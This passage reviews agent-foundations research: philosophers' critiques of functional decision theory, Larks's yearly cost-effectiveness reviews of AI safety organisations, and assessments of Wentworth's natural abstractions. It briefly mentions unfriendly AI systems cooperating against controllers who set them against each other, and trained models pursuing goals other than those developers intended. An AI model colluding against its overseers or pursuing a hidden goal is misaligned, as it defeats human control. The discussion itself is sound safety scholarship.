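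One of Schwarz's complaints was that the paper confused the question of what would happen if you made a choice with the question of what would happen if FDT recommended it. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the one for the million is empty. If you took only that box, in the ordinary English sense, you would get nothing. If FDT recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have foreseen it, and you would be looking at a million dollars. FDT needs the second question, but Schwarz found that much of the paper was written as though both had the same answer.

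He also doubted Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce carries over to FDT. The theorem derives a rule for maximising expected utility from simpler rules about preferences. It assumes that when an agent supposes an act, the act takes place in the supposed situation. But FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers because people who would refuse rarely face blackmail. To suppose that FDT recommends refusing is therefore to suppose a situation in which the agent probably never faces blackmail and so never refuses.

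Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision. A commenter on *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, a critical essay from 2023, had read Schwarz's piece when it came out and thought the major news in it was that such a well-qualified philosopher considered the paper potentially publishable.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a paper on the same theory, had more success. Benjamin Levinstein, an academic decision theorist, and Soares presented a version of it at a workshop in 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in May 2020.

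Their main new case against CDT is a story about Death, who predicts people's movements perfectly. Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow and has already chosen where he will be. You can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for free, and if you and Death are in different places, you gain $1,000 worth of extra life. You can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you, so you come out $500 ahead. If Death is elsewhere, the climb leaves you $1 behind.

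A follower of CDT takes Death's location as fixed. Wherever Death is, both cities are better than the mountain, so they go to one of the cities, meet Death and get nothing. A follower of FDT reasons that Death's prediction depends on the same function as the decision, climbs the mountain and gets $500. EDT also recommends the climb, so Levinstein and Soares use another case against EDT. In it, an honest and accurate predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either your house has no termites and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. EDT recommends paying, because paying is a sign that the house has no termites. FDT recommends keeping the money, because the termites don't depend on the decision.

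The journal paper was also more modest than the workshop version, which said that EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples". The published abstract leaves out "fatal". The anonymised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, and that FDT will remain "underspecified in important respects" until someone explains how to reason about mathematical impossibilities. When MIRI announced the paper in 2017, it said simply that FDT gains more utility than all earlier theories in every case considered.

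The two papers share a theory and an author, but only one was rejected, which supports Schwarz's explanation that the rejected paper's main problem was presentation. A co-author who knew the discipline probably helped the other paper.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains the best-known objection. William MacAskill is a philosopher, though by his own account "not much of a decision theorist". He wrote the essay after Carl Shulman suggested a quick way to explore why academics and MIRI's supporters disagreed. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in Left, which will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note telling you that she predicted Right,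 and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Nobody else is left in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

According to MacAskill, under FDT you should take Left and burn, because if your function had returned "Left", the simulation would have too, and there would be no bomb. He thinks this violates the principle, which any decision theory should respect, that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

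Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied that the choice looks different to someone who has not yet seen the boxes. Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars. Someone who would take Right on seeing a bomb almost certainly pays $100, while someone who would take Left almost certainly finds no bomb and has an expected loss of D/10^24. Left is the better plan unless D is more than $10^26, about a trillion times the world's yearly economic output. Demski compared someone who complains on seeing the bomb to a gambler who took excellent odds and happened to lose.

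The arithmetic is right, but the comparison ignores that a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back, while the person in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live. A defender of FDT can answer that the predictor leaves bombs for people who would change their minds at this point. That is true, and it shows why one would want to be a person who takes Left. MacAskill can agree and still deny that taking Left is rational once the bomb is in view, because he judges what sort of person to be separately from what to do.

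Wei Dai, who proposed a closely related theory called updateless decision theory (UDT), noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, as any sensible person would. In that case, you see a bomb only if the predictor has made her one mistake in a trillion trillion, and UDT agrees that you should pay the $100. The objection works only if the predictor showed the simulation a bomb.

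In that version, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. A selfish person could reason that the simulation will end either way, so only the real person's fate matters, and the real person should take Right. Dai conceded that UDT can't give this answer, because it ranks whole histories of the world and has no way to mark one of two identical copies as "me", so it makes an agent care about its copies. He thought this might be a defect in a theory for humans, but saw no reason to build an AI with that kind of selfishness.

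In a milder example from Schwarz, paying a blackmailer $1 would save you from ruin, and you know you will never face such a situation again. He calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The Bomb case has the same limit. It shows what accepting FDT commits people to, but they can accept that consequence without contradicting themselves.

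### Which functions count as the same

Applying FDT requires knowing which things in the world depend on the agent's function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" there, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". He thinks there is no further fact about which it means. If he is right, there is no fact about whether Newcomb's predictor ran the agent's function, and FDT gives no definite advice.

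Demski accepted that FDT still needs an account of which computation a physical system performs, but thought that other subjects need one too. For example, anyone who believes that suffering depends on which computation a brain performs must also believe that there is a fact about which one it performs. This is a fair reply to someone who holds that view of the mind, but it leaves the problem unsolved for both subjects.

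The case of two calculators may also be easier than the usual one, since a predictor will rarely have an exact copy of the agent. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). If the predictor's model is only similar to the agent, it computes a different function, and FDT needs an account of what that function would have returned if the agent's had returned something else. One could use the ordinary probability that the model says "one box" given that the agent takes one. But if the predictor only checks for a gene that people who take both boxes tend to have, the choice is still evidence about the gene, so this version of FDT would take one box. It would also give up smoking in the lesion problem, which FDT's supporters criticize EDT for recommending.

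Levinstein and Soares say that if the predictor looks only at eye colour, and 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, a blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both. But if Death consults an appointment book that reliably lists where you will be, they say the book's contents depend on your function, even though the book doesn't compute anything. Each verdict is plausible, but Levinstein and Soares give no general rule that produces both, and they say FDT's supporters need one. MacAskill objected that most ways of predicting people resemble checking eye colour more than running a simulation, so FDT would take both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. Demski answered that taking both may be right when the prediction method is so crude.

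A related difficulty is that a mathematical function can't return anything other than what it does, so "if my function returned something else" supposes that a mathematical truth is false. Schwarz pointed out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a supposition. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Demski thought logical induction offered part of an answer, because it allows probabilities for mathematical claims without certainty about everything that follows from them. But he granted that it had so far produced something closer to EDT's way of supposing than to FDT's.

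Kocurek, an outside philosopher, later took up this problem, although he prefers CDT. His *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) argues that it seldom arises for people. There could have been nine planets instead of eight, even though the number eight could not have been nine. In the same way, "my decision function" can mean whatever function I happen to use, and I could have used a different one. Someone who doesn't know exactly which function they use can therefore suppose a different output without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz had wondered in 2018 why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't do something like this.

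Kocurek adds that the escape may not work for an AI system that can read its own source code and knows exactly which function it computes. For such systems, he proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, while the theorist describing the agent keeps using ordinary logic and probability. He doesn't claim to have a complete theory, and rational agents would still have to pick out the reasonable reinterpretations from a vast number.

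Even a complete theory of this kind would leave a practical gap. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which is sympathetic to FDT, says the theory's biggest open problem is that nobody has a method for detecting these dependencies from raw data. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) gives up on defining sameness in the abstract and offers a working criterion instead, describing this as a plan to "retreat and declare victory". The criterion may be enough for an engineer comparing two programs, but settling for it concedes much of MacAskill's criticism of the general theory.

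### What counts as winning

Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument is that followers of FDT end up with more of what they want. Whether this is true depends on how one counts. For example, in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a follower of FDT takes one box whatever it contains, and a follower of CDT takes both.

| | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT |
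|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone who plays | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Those who see a million dollars | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those who see an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |

Whether they see a full box or an empty one, followers of CDT get $1,000 more than followers of FDT in the same situation. But they get $979,000 less on average, because the predictor fills the box for 99% of FDT's followers and only 1% of CDT's. Yudkowsky and Soares judge the theories by this average. Schwarz thinks it is more informative to compare people who face the same choice, regardless of how they came to face it, though he admits he can't prove this is the better test.

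Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how the agent decides. A problem where a predictor paid only people who always choose the alphabetically first option would be unfair, because it would reward a method of deciding. Schwarz replied that supporters of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. In the discussion of a published reply to his essay, someone raised the possibility that a person might punish agents for using CDT, and Schwarz answered that this is what happens in Newcomb's problem.

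MacAskill thinks FDT's supporters confuse a standard with a method. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but "don't bring your queen out too early" is better advice than "checkmate your opponent". CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT as a method to live by. The best method depends on the world, and it would be wise to follow something other than FDT if people burned its followers at the stake.

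Demski agreed that the paper "dropped the ball" by not defining fairness in a simple setting, and supplied a definition from UDT. Under this definition, the agent lists every situation it might end up in, with the probabilities it assigned before observing anything, and chooses the complete plan with the highest expected value. MacAskill had objected that this standard would make you order an avocado sandwich because you once expected to prefer avocado, even after you had tasted both and preferred hummus. Demski is right about the sandwich, because you can plan to order whichever you turn out to like, and this plan does better by the original probabilities than always ordering avocado. His definition gives a precise meaning to the claim that FDT wins for a single agent, though he noted that it doesn't cover several players or logical uncertainty.

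Demski's best argument is that a follower of CDT who could choose a decision theory for future problems would often pick FDT, while a follower of FDT would stay with FDT. This doesn't settle which standard to use, because supporters of CDT have long accepted that it sometimes pays to be irrational. If someone offers a million dollars to people disposed to act foolishly, a sensible person would want that disposition. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes writers on decision theory for frequently saying that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. The critics of the 2017 paper were right on that point.

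### What a journal's verdict can show

Schwarz puts the acceptance rate of highly ranked philosophy journals below 5%. In an invented example, a tenth of submissions are strong, and a journal accepts 20% of strong papers and 3% of the others, for an overall rate of 4.7%. An acceptance then raises the probability that a paper is strong from 10% to 43%, while a rejection lowers it only to 8%. The publication of *Cheating Death in Damascus* is therefore much better evidence about its quality than the earlier rejection. It is evidence that the paper makes an interesting point and argues for it competently by the discipline's standards, which is what referees look for.

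It is much weaker evidence that the theory is true. Even Levinstein seems to have supported it only partly. His profile at the University of Illinois described him as a proponent of FDT "on some days", and Bentham's Bulldog, who had counted him as the theory's one adherent among academic decision theorists, later corrected the number to zero. A commenter on the same essay objected that many of the most accomplished philosophers now work partly at AI companies and independent research organisations, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. Both claims sound like impressions, and a survey would be more useful.

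Academics have also given FDT attention without agreeing with it. Kocurek defends it against one objection but does not believe it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls FDT "an interesting alternative" and then sides with CDT. It presents a series of problems, starting with a lesion that makes people want to smoke, moving to a lesion that affects which decision rule they use, and ending with Newcomb's problem, and it challenges opponents of CDT to say where in the series CDT first goes wrong. FDT's supporters can answer that CDT goes wrong once something in the problem models the agent's decision, but they then need an account of what counts as a model, which is still missing. Academics who write such replies evidently think FDT deserves an answer, which most amateur proposals in philosophy do not receive.

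None of these judges had to ask whether FDT would make AI safer. Bentham's Bulldog holds that decision theories are about rationality, not about how to program an AI, and the commenter called this winning by definition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) likewise traces the deadlock over the Bomb case to the two sides' different aims. MacAskill did consider what to code into an AI, and expected the answer to be "far messier" than any of the three theories because it would depend on the world and on the system's computing power.

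Some objections also become more or less important when the agent is an AI system. The Bomb case matters less if Dai is right, because nobody has to build an AI that cares about itself but not its copies. But a program may know its own code, so the objection about impossible suppositions becomes more serious if Kocurek is right. Philosophers' rejections of FDT based on the Bomb case may therefore be of little use to AI researchers, while the technical complaints in Schwarz's report are about parts of the theory that a programmer would need.

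Schwarz also proposed a different design, an agent that follows CDT but cares about others as well as itself. Suppose two clones each face five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But suppose each clone cares equally about both sentences. If the other clone stays silent, the total is two years for silence and ten for confessing. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so CDT can recommend it without any new theory. Schwarz would build an agent like this for a world like ours and accept that it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because such situations practically never arise. That is a reasonable bet for humans but less safe for software, since a developer can copy a program and watch what the copy does before deciding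 how to treat the original.

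## Yearly reviews that compare output with budgets

A donor has to choose between whole organisations and would like to know how much good research each one produces for its money, whereas a journal referee judges one paper without considering its cost. Every December from 2016 to 2021, a donor who writes online as Larks tried to answer this question for the whole field of AI safety. Larks, who works in finance, compared the job to a securities analyst's and to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities.

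Larks ended the reviews with his own donations. He wrote them in a cipher that moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that readers would form a view before they saw his. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019) recommended that people who only wanted to know Larks's favourites search the review for the word "conclusions".

### How Larks judged an organisation

Larks read each organisation's papers from the past year and asked what each paper added, and whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. He relied on these questions because nobody can measure how much a paper lowers the risk from AI, whereas GiveWell can estimate how many years of life a charity adds and an investor can look at profits. He mostly left out conferences and public outreach, because an outsider can't tell who deserves the credit when opinion changes.

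When several organisations shared a paper, most of the credit went to the one where the first author worked. MIRI got only part of the credit for the grain of truth problem paper because the paper's lead author, Jan Leike, had been at the Australian National University. Open Philanthropy's external reviewers never read this paper, but Larks found the mathematics "pretty impressive" and listed it among the five most valuable of 2016.

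Comparing a year's output with a year's spending gives an organisation's average cost-effectiveness. A donor also has to guess what an extra dollar would add, which may be much less. In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess this by asking for papers by MIRI's newer staff, which Larks thought was plausibly a mistake. Companies sometimes buy growth to hide a weak core business. Similarly, a research group's new people could write good papers while its founders and early staff produce less and less, and someone who read only the new people's papers would miss the decline.

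From 2018 Larks also estimated how urgently each organisation needed money, roughly by dividing its cash and promised grants by the next year's budget. At the end of 2019 MIRI had $9.35 million and planned to spend $6.8 million the next year, so it could last about 1.4 years without new donations. Larks at first thought one year's reserves were plenty. A reader pointed out that a charity with one fundraising drive a year and one year's reserves will be nearly bankrupt every year, and Larks agreed that 18 months was probably more reasonable.

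Larks weighed output against resources by judgement rather than by a formula. In 2017 he reviewed six papers from MIRI, which spent about $1.9 million that year, and six from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a tiny group that spent about $117,000. MIRI therefore spent more than $300,000 a paper and GCRI less than $20,000. Two of GCRI's papers were general introductions to catastrophic risk, while hardly anyone else would have written MIRI's, so he did not treat the papers as equally valuable. On cost per paper alone, nobody should have given MIRI anything. Larks admitted that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science", and gave significant sums to both.

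Larks's judgement was least reliable on the mathematics. He did this reading around a full-time job and did not generally check proofs. He wrote that he hadn't really followed the maths in *Inductive Coherence*, and he spent little time on *Asymptotic Convergence* because MIRI told him that later work had superseded it. In 2019 he called it a paradox that he thought technical papers were much more valuable than strategy essays but, as a non-expert, found the essays much easier to evaluate.

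Readers sometimes caught Larks's mistakes. His 2019 review praised *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper is about what can happen when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it for. Larks described such a model as a "sub-agent" of the training process, and a commenter replied that it is a trained model that happens to carry out a search, not a part of that process.

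The reviews are poor evidence about whether a theorem is true or was hard to prove. Their advantage is that one person read the whole field's output for six years and had to decide where to donate his own money. Open Philanthropy's 2016 write-up, as Larks complained, did not compare donating to MIRI with donating to any other organisation.

Even this comparison was incomplete. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford asked Larks to leave it out in 2017, although he thought it would have been a strong candidate. He also never found a way to compare the value of different kinds of research. In 2018 he wrote that people who expect advanced AI to grow out of current machine learning should lean towards the research centre CHAI, and that people who want to reason directly about far more capable systems should lean towards MIRI. Comparing output with budgets can't determine which kind of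 research is more valuable, because that is the same question of relevance that divided Dewey and Soares.

Larks was also less of an outsider than a securities analyst should be. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI before it took that name, had donated to it for years, and had friends there and at most of the other organisations. He disclosed all this and suggested that readers worried about bias give extra weight to the groups where he had no friends, though he also knew less about them. By 2021 he had so many conflicts of interest, some confidential, that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation in the review.

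### MIRI's results from 2016 to 2020

| Year | MIRI's spending | What Larks reviewed under MIRI's name | His assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.75 million | 8 papers | *Logical Induction* "very impressive" |
| 2017 | $1.9 million | 6 papers | Something of a "down year" if only papers count |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | 4 blog posts or series | "Essentially nothing" published |
| 2019 | $6.05 million | 2 papers | One excellent paper, most other work hidden |
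| 2020 | $7.5 million | 3 forum posts or series | Insightful posts, but MIRI very hard to evaluate |

The counts leave out books, essays for general readers in the first two years, and nearly all the papers that other organisations led.

Larks liked MIRI's work in 2016 much better than Open Philanthropy's advisers did, partly because he had seen *Logical Induction*. He valued it as a model of a reasoner that other researchers could prove things about before anyone could build one. He also put a paper by Andrew Critch of MIRI in his top five. It concerns two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it can find a proof that the other will. They can find these proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Under this theorem, if a system can prove that a statement is true provided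 it is provable, then it can prove the statement. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, so that programs with limited time can use it too. Larks thought the paper was a reasonable step forward, and also a warning that someone who hoped to control several unfriendly AI systems by setting them against each other might find that they cooperated.

He was nevertheless more confident that FHI's research would be useful, because it addressed AI safety more directly. If someone could build general AI just by adding layers to a neural network, he wrote, MIRI's plan might not work. He gave to both, but somewhat more to MIRI, because he believed nobody else would do its research if it stopped. He thought MIRI's new plan to work on machine learning might be a mistake, because other researchers could do that work.

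Three of the six papers in 2017 seemed to Larks to be mainly clearer explanations of older ideas: a shorter account of logical induction, *Functional Decision Theory* and *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The *Journal of Philosophy* later accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, as MIRI reminded Larks in 2019. The two judgments are compatible because a clear statement of the theory was new to philosophers, while Larks had been reading about it for years.

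He engaged more with another of Critch's papers, about two people who agree to share an AI system but believe different things about the world. Suppose one is sure it will rain tomorrow and the other is sure it won't. Both will accept a deal in which the system serves the first person if it rains and the second if it doesn't, since each expects to win. Critch showed that the best agreements generally work like this, and that over time the system gives more and more weight to whoever predicted better. Larks objected to the set-up rather than the proof, as the 2016 reviewers had when they complained about definitions. He took the result as a reason to doubt the assumption that people judge the deal by their present beliefs. He would want a system to use what it learned about the world to serve him, not to conclude that he was "a moron with a bad world model" and ignore him.

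Overall, Larks saw MIRI in 2017 as a "long-shot bet" on one particular picture of how AI would develop, but "basically irreplaceable" if that picture was right. This helps explain why people with similar opinions of the research could disagree about funding it. The bet can be worth making even if it will probably fail, but then a donor needs some way to notice if the odds get worse.

A calendar year is also an awkward unit for judging theoretical research. *Logical Induction* came after years of failed attempts, but Larks counted all of it in 2016. He refused to credit it again in 2017, which is fair but makes 2017 look worse than 2016 even if MIRI's researchers were working just as well.

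### Research that donors cannot read

In November 2018 MIRI announced that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Organisations adopt such policies because they worry that some research could also help people build dangerous AI. A year earlier, Larks had understood that MIRI would add secret research to its existing programmes, and had not expected nearly everything to become secret.

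He found this "very awkward to deal with". He didn't want researchers to publish something dangerous because they needed donations, and if the world needed secret research, it was not clear who would do it much better than MIRI. But an organisation may also publish nothing because it has found nothing, because its staff enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or because it is doing something wrong. Donors who fund anyone who claims to have important secrets will sooner or later fund a fraud. Secrecy also hides good work from potential recruits, who may conclude that the field is unproductive.

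A reviewer can value the hidden work by assuming it resembles what the same people did before. Larks usually put a lot of weight on past results, and MIRI's had impressed him. But that record gets older every year, and MIRI was quickly growing its budget and hiring people for new projects. He granted that MIRI's researchers were intelligent and probably believed their work mattered, but pointed out that talented groups have often spent years on pointless work when nobody outside could see it.

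It would be better if a few large donors acted as trusted inspectors, reading the secret research and telling everyone else whether it deserved support. Larks had not heard of MIRI having such an arrangement. Inspectors would need the right expertise and enough independence to deliver bad news. They would be hard to find, since Open Philanthropy had struggled to find qualified reviewers even for public papers. Small donors would also have to accept a verdict without the reasons, as they already did with the anonymous review of *Logical Induction* in 2017.

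Larks briefly considered two other kinds of reassurance. Donors could rely on the researchers' character if the researchers had unusually strict morals, but he didn't think this was true of MIRI or many other organisations. Donors could also hope that employees would expose any wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret, which might reveal fraud but wouldn't show whether honest researchers were making progress.

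The remaining option is to judge an organisation by what it publishes and discount the rest. A researcher with MIRI funding argued for this in the comments on the 2019 review. In this view, spending on secret work is like spending on management. Donors would prefer less of it, other things equal, but they can still ask whether the visible results justify the total. However, the discount is hard to choose. Suppose an organisation spends $6 million, and a donor thinks the public part of its work was worth $1.5 million. The spending was worthwhile only if the secret part was worth at least another $4.5 million on average, for example if it had a 50% chance of being worth $9 million. The donor has no visible evidence to show whether 50% is a better guess than 5%.

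Larks in effect gave MIRI's undisclosed research very little credit. In both 2018 and 2019 he wrote that he could not give to MIRI "in good faith" without more disclosure, despite having donated for many years. He added that its budget was already large. His decision was reasonable for a donor whose whole method was to read the output, but he based it on what he could verify, so it shouldn't count as a finding that the undisclosed research was bad.

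One commenter thought that the policy had made less difference than Larks supposed, because hardly anyone outside MIRI had checked its research even when it was public. Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong had engaged with it, but most of academia and industry had not. Someone else replied that Open Philanthropy had checked, and had given MIRI a large grant because of one paper. The first commenter accepted this and hoped that MIRI would write up at least a few clear results over the next few years, which the grant gives it good reason to do.

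MIRI's reports on itself were another possible source of evidence. In 2019 it said that progress had been slower than it expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought such reports mostly reflect how much an organisation likes to promote itself. The same commenter disagreed, arguing that a group asking for money has little reason to invent bad news. The commenter had the better argument, since just after Larks published his 2020 review, MIRI announced that its main research direction since 2017 was not making much progress.

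### Vouching for people

Some donors had information that Larks lacked. In 2017 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave $10,000 to MIRI and called it the best donation option he knew of "by a wide margin". He based this on public and private information and his own analysis, and he published some of the private information to help others decide. He also told readers to give to another AI safety organisation if their own private information favoured it.

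A recommendation like this is valuable because someone who has spent time with researchers can tell whether they work hard, admit mistakes and care about the problem, none of which appears in a paper. Mowshowitz's sincerity was never much in doubt, and although his $10,000 donation confirms it, the donation can't show that he was right about the mathematics or about how AI would develop. Readers who don't know him first have to decide whether to trust his judgement, which may be no easier than judging MIRI.

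Posts supporting an organisation during its fundraising season are also subject to selection, because people who know the organisation and have doubts about it mostly keep quiet. A reader should want to know how many other well-informed people decided not to vouch for it.

Larks distrusted inside information for a related reason. He thought that it "invariably favours those you are close to socially", and that many funders in the San Francisco area found a clever person who "gets it" and funded them. He expected this to overfund good talkers and friends of the donors. He had already objected to the personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed in its 2016 write-up on MIRI, saying he would normally hope that analysts didn't live with the people they assess. He proposed that people with close knowledge fund new groups, which have no record, and that strangers fund older groups based on their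 results, much as private investors back a start-up before the public can buy its shares. MIRI's policy reversed this order, because it meant that only insiders could evaluate an organisation nearly two decades old.

### Counting papers and citations

Citation counts avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on friendships or on one reader's grasp of the mathematics. In 2020 Riedel and Deibel compiled a database of AI safety papers and ranked organisations by citations for 2016 to 2020, separating technical research from work about the field, such as strategy. CHAI came second in technical research and MIRI third. FHI came first in the other category, ahead of GCRI. Jess Riedel had commented on drafts of Larks's first two reviews.

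MIRI's third place looks good for an organisation that had published so little since 2018, but less so given its budget. From 2018 to 2020 MIRI spent about $17.3 million, more than three times the roughly $5.1 million CHAI spent, and got fewer citations. Larks, who reported the ranking in his 2020 review, did not make this comparison, and it would be unfair to rely on it heavily. CHAI belongs to a university, where other budgets may pay for some of the people who write its papers. MIRI's total includes spending on secret research and, in 2020, on places outside Berkeley where staff could live and work together during the pandemic.

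The larger problem is that citation counts depend on how many researchers work in the same field. CHAI's papers on learning human preferences may be useful to thousands of machine learning researchers. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-checking proofs belongs to a very small field, so it could be the best paper of its year on the subject and still have few citations. Citation counts also include papers that criticize the work, such as philosophers' published objections to functional decision theory.

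More recent figures don't fill the gap. The 2025 analysis of the field's growth counted staff and organisations, which are inputs to the research and don't measure its output.

Paper and citation counts also miss much of what agent foundations researchers produce, because the researchers often publish in online forums. When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, it pointed him to a set of forum posts about agents that can model each other. If each agent's choice depends on a prediction of the other's, the predictions and choices have to agree. The researchers had turned the search for such an agreement into a topology problem and solved it. Larks thought the posts looked interesting but treated them as work in progress and decided to wait for papers. He acknowledged that MIRI's research had slowed down in 2017 only if the posts were left out, and that it might have been speeding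 up if they were counted.

Larks had a good reason for wanting papers, since a finished paper states its assumptions and collects the argument in one place, while a series of posts may make sense only to readers who have followed the discussion for months. But a paper can also omit context that shows why the work matters. In 2021 he reviewed a paper on systems that learn by imitating a teacher. The accompanying forum post explained that the work was about trained models that pursue goals of their own, the subject of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The paper never used the usual term for such models, perhaps because of its academic reviewers, and Larks found its importance much harder to see without it.

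Alex Flint, who had also commented on Larks's early drafts, praised the 2020 review for not counting outputs. He thought that what matters is "depth", meaning how far a piece of work advances people's understanding of how to build safe AI. He had no quick way to recognise depth, and even years later he found it very hard to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had moved the subject forward. If he is right, a review written each December about work that is at most a year old will often miss what matters most. It may also push researchers towards work they can finish by December. In the discussion of Flint's essay, another participant blamed the lack of deep work in academia on the constant pressure to publish. As one remedy, Larks had planned in 2018 to start paying individual researchers after they had done something useful, without an application, so that they wouldn't have to promise results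 in advance.

By 2020 Larks had relaxed his rule about papers. His review that year covered three forum posts or series by MIRI's staff. One was *Cartesian Frames*, in which Scott Garrabrant describes an agent by the choices open to it and lets the same situation be divided into agent and environment in different ways. Larks left out infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent can learn in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. In 2021 a reader asked why he had omitted it two years running. Larks answered that on reflection the work did seem to be affiliated with MIRI, so perhaps he should have included it, and that he might add it later if he had time.

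Another comment quoted MIRI's own summary of 2020, which named *Cartesian Frames* and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public research that year. The most thorough reader in the field had missed infra-Bayesianism, and he had struggled with Kosoy's work before. He had called one of her earlier papers impressive but said he didn't really understand it, and in 2018 he described her research agenda as a worthy contribution that he hadn't had time to review. Few things are harder for a part-time reviewer to assess than difficult mathematics with an unclear affiliation, spread over a series of forum posts. By then, such work was a large part of what remained public in agent foundations.

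## Critiques of later research programmes by other alignment researchers

Since Larks's last review in 2021, the most detailed public evaluations of agent foundations have come from alignment researchers outside the programme they are judging. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner examined John Wentworth's theory. He had published it over several years in so many blog posts that the reviewers added a reading guide, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*. They also discussed the theory with Wentworth in person and showed him a draft.

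In this work, an abstraction is a short summary that leaves out most of the detail. An engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track only the voltages, or ignore the voltages too and treat the chip as a logic circuit, and still predict most of what the computer will do. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world allows many good summaries like these, and that very different minds will arrive at the same ones. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise wipes out the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. A robot avoiding the cat would have the same reasons to track the cat's position and direction and ignore its hairs.

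If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for advanced AI, developers can expect to find something close to the human concepts "tree" and "person" inside a system, which would make it much easier to understand. In the best case, AI systems would also learn human values as a natural abstraction, and quite crude methods might be enough to align them.

Chan and colleagues split the hypothesis into nine claims, several of which they illustrate with a rotating gear. One claim is that minds draw on the same small set of information, such as the gear's speed and temperature, and ignore details such as the thermal motion of a single atom. Another is that this information comes in separate pieces. Otherwise, one mind might track the speed while another tracked only twice the speed plus three times the temperature, and they would struggle to understand each other.

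Other claims concern the mathematics. Wentworth proposed that natural abstractions consist of redundant information, which one can read from many different parts of a system. For example, one can work out how fast a gear turns from any small patch of it, but not the velocity of an atom on the other side.

### Theorems and proofs

Wentworth usually published proof sketches, so Chan and Lang wrote out full proofs of his two main theorems, whereas Open Philanthropy's external reviewers had checked MIRI's proofs in 2016 by reading them.

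Chan took the Telephone theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. It is about a chain of variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each of which depends only on the one before. Let I(X₁; Xₙ) be the amount of information that the nth variable contains about the first. This amount can never rise along the chain or fall below zero:

I(X₁; X₂) ≥ I(X₁; X₃) ≥ I(X₁; X₄) ≥ … ≥ 0.

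The amount of information must therefore level off, after which each step passes on nearly all that remains. Wentworth concluded that information far from its source either has disappeared or depends on something that stays the same from one step to the next.

Suppose each player passes on a yes-or-no message and gets it wrong 10% of the time. After n steps, the message is right with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. That is 90% after one step, 76% after three and 50.6% after twenty, which is hardly better than a guess. The message can survive a very long line only if players further along make fewer and fewer mistakes.

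Lang proved Wentworth's generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. The generalisation applies to large systems in which each part interacts with only a few others. If a short summary of such a system captures everything the data can reveal about some unknown quantities, then most of the system follows a fairly simple type of probability distribution, from the family that includes the bell curve.

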